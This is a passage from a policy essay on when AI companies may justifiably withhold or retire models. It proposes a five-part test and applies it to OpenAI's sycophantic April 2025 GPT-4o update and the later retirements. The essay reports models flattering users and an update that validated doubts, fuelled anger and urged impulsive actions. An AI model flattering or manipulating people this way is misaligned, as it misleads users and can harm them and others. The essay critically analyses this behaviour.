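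This is good guidance for the woman's quarrel, since the model can ask whether she really wants to send a second harsh message and then let her decide. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are so easy that they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case because most people have regretted one, but it is much harder to know what to do for a user who has spent a year with a flattering model and likes how it has changed her.

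OpenAI wrote this guidance for a model's replies, and it doesn't say when the company should withhold a model. But if a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user would want on reflection as her decision, a company shouldn't either. If the company predicts that most users would reject flattery on reflection, it has a reason to ask them, but only a weak reason to remove the model without asking.

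Anthropic's standard gives more weight to reflection. Under its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. A user who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. Someone who asks Claude to settle every quarrel might be less happy on reflection, though under the constitution, that is for the person to judge.

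Both companies have published standards that their models don't always meet. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic's figures on relationships show that Claude still flatters people. A published standard is still useful because outsiders can compare it with what the models do.

European consumer law has a similar standard, but it concerns decisions instead of reflection. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that cause, or are likely to cause, the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, is such a decision, so continuing to use a chatbot might be one too.

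Suppose the firm advertises the flattering model as impartial, and most users would pick the candid one if they knew the truth. The firm would probably be breaking the rule, and a regulator wouldn't need to show that anyone's life had got worse. The directive covers misinformation and some manipulation, but if the firm describes the model honestly and uses no undue pressure, a user's later regret isn't enough to show a breach. The directive also does little for the friend, who made no transaction. The usual remedy would be to stop the practice, so the firm might be able to keep the model and correct the advert.

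The EU's AI Act makes almost the same comparison as the consumer rule, between what a person decided and what they would otherwise have decided. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This is a better standard for withholding a model than the consumer rule, because a firm that takes a product away from everyone should have to show more than that the product changed people's decisions.

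### A test for withholding

A firm that wants to withhold a model for its users' good should be able to meet five conditions:

- It has evidence that users' choices conflict with their own aims. The best evidence would be that many users switch when they learn how the model behaves, and still prefer the alternative both on a calm day and after a quarrel.
- The harm is serious or widespread enough to outweigh what users would lose, including comfort.
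- Milder means, such as labels, a different default, optional locks or changes to certain replies, have failed or would clearly fail.
- Existing users get enough notice and help to adjust.
- Somebody outside the firm can examine the evidence and publish a disagreement.

If the firm withholds the model to prevent harm to other people, it doesn't need the evidence about users' own aims, because the friend's interests count whatever the woman wants. The other conditions still apply.

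How much evidence the firm needs depends on what users would lose and how urgent the harm is. If it delays a new model for a month, users keep what they already have and the firm can reverse its decision, so a reasonable suspicion of harm may be enough. Retiring a model that people have used for a year takes more away, so the firm should measure the harm first. If a model is encouraging people to hurt themselves, the firm should act at once and arrange the outside review afterwards.

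The hardest condition to meet is that milder measures would not work, since a firm must try them or have good evidence from elsewhere. A firm that withdraws a flattering model because it assumes labels don't work is guessing until it has tested which model users choose when they know how often each one agrees with people.

The condition about outside review is also demanding. A firm could let independent researchers examine its A/B tests and delayed surveys, and promise in advance not to block publication. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec. Asking is worthwhile, but it doesn't let people check whether a particular model harmed anyone.

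### The April 2025 update

Before the launch, OpenAI had little evidence against the April 2025 update beyond its testers' unease. That evidence would not have been enough to justify permanently banning such a model.

But OpenAI could have delayed the launch instead of banning the update. Users would have kept the version they already had while it spent a few weeks measuring sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the testers' unease was a good reason to check. The possible harm was also considerable. In its account of the episode, OpenAI writes that the update went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. An update that fuels anger could easily make the woman's quarrel worse, which would hurt her friend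 too.

OpenAI therefore had sufficient reason to delay the update, and good reason to withdraw it once the problem was clear. Users had only had the new version for a few days, so few can have depended on it. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Since users would lose so little from a rollback, OpenAI could reasonably withdraw the update without waiting to see whether new instructions to the model would fix the problem.

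OpenAI met the condition about outside review least well. The public complained, but only OpenAI could see the data on how people had used the model. It has since proposed an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would test some models before launch. This would give it more opinions, but volunteers who like trying new models may not resemble people who turn to the app after a quarrel. OpenAI would also still decide how to use their feedback.

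### The retirements of August 2025 and February 2026

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 clearly failed the notice condition. Subscribers told the company they needed more time, and it accepted this by restoring the model for them. It did not restore the model for non-subscribers, who had the same need.

The 2026 retirement is harder to judge because OpenAI didn't claim to be protecting anyone. Its announcement describes an ordinary business decision about a model that few people still used. If that was the real reason, the retirement was not paternalistic, and OpenAI didn't have to show that GPT-4o was bad for its users, since firms may stop maintaining old products. But OpenAI had invited people to rely on the model and knew from the August protests that some were attached to it, so it still owed them a considerate transition.

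The evidence OpenAI has published would not justify retiring GPT-4o to protect users. The people still using it had paid for a subscription and chose it over newer models they could also use. Their choice is better evidence of what they wanted than a thumbs-up, though they may have misunderstood how much the model flattered them. OpenAI has published no test of whether they would have switched if they had known.

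OpenAI did offer one milder alternative, controls for warmth in its newer models. It seems not to have labeled GPT-4o itself, for example with a note that the model agrees with users more often than newer ones do. It left the model available to developers, which suggests the aim was not to keep people away from GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave better notice than in August, but the terms favoured the wrong people. Organisations, which can usually move their custom tools to another model without much distress, had about nine weeks, while people who had confided in GPT-4o every night had 15 days. OpenAI could instead have closed GPT-4o to new users, labelled it clearly, and let existing users keep it for another six months. That would have kept new users from becoming attached and given those who already were time to find someone else to talk to.
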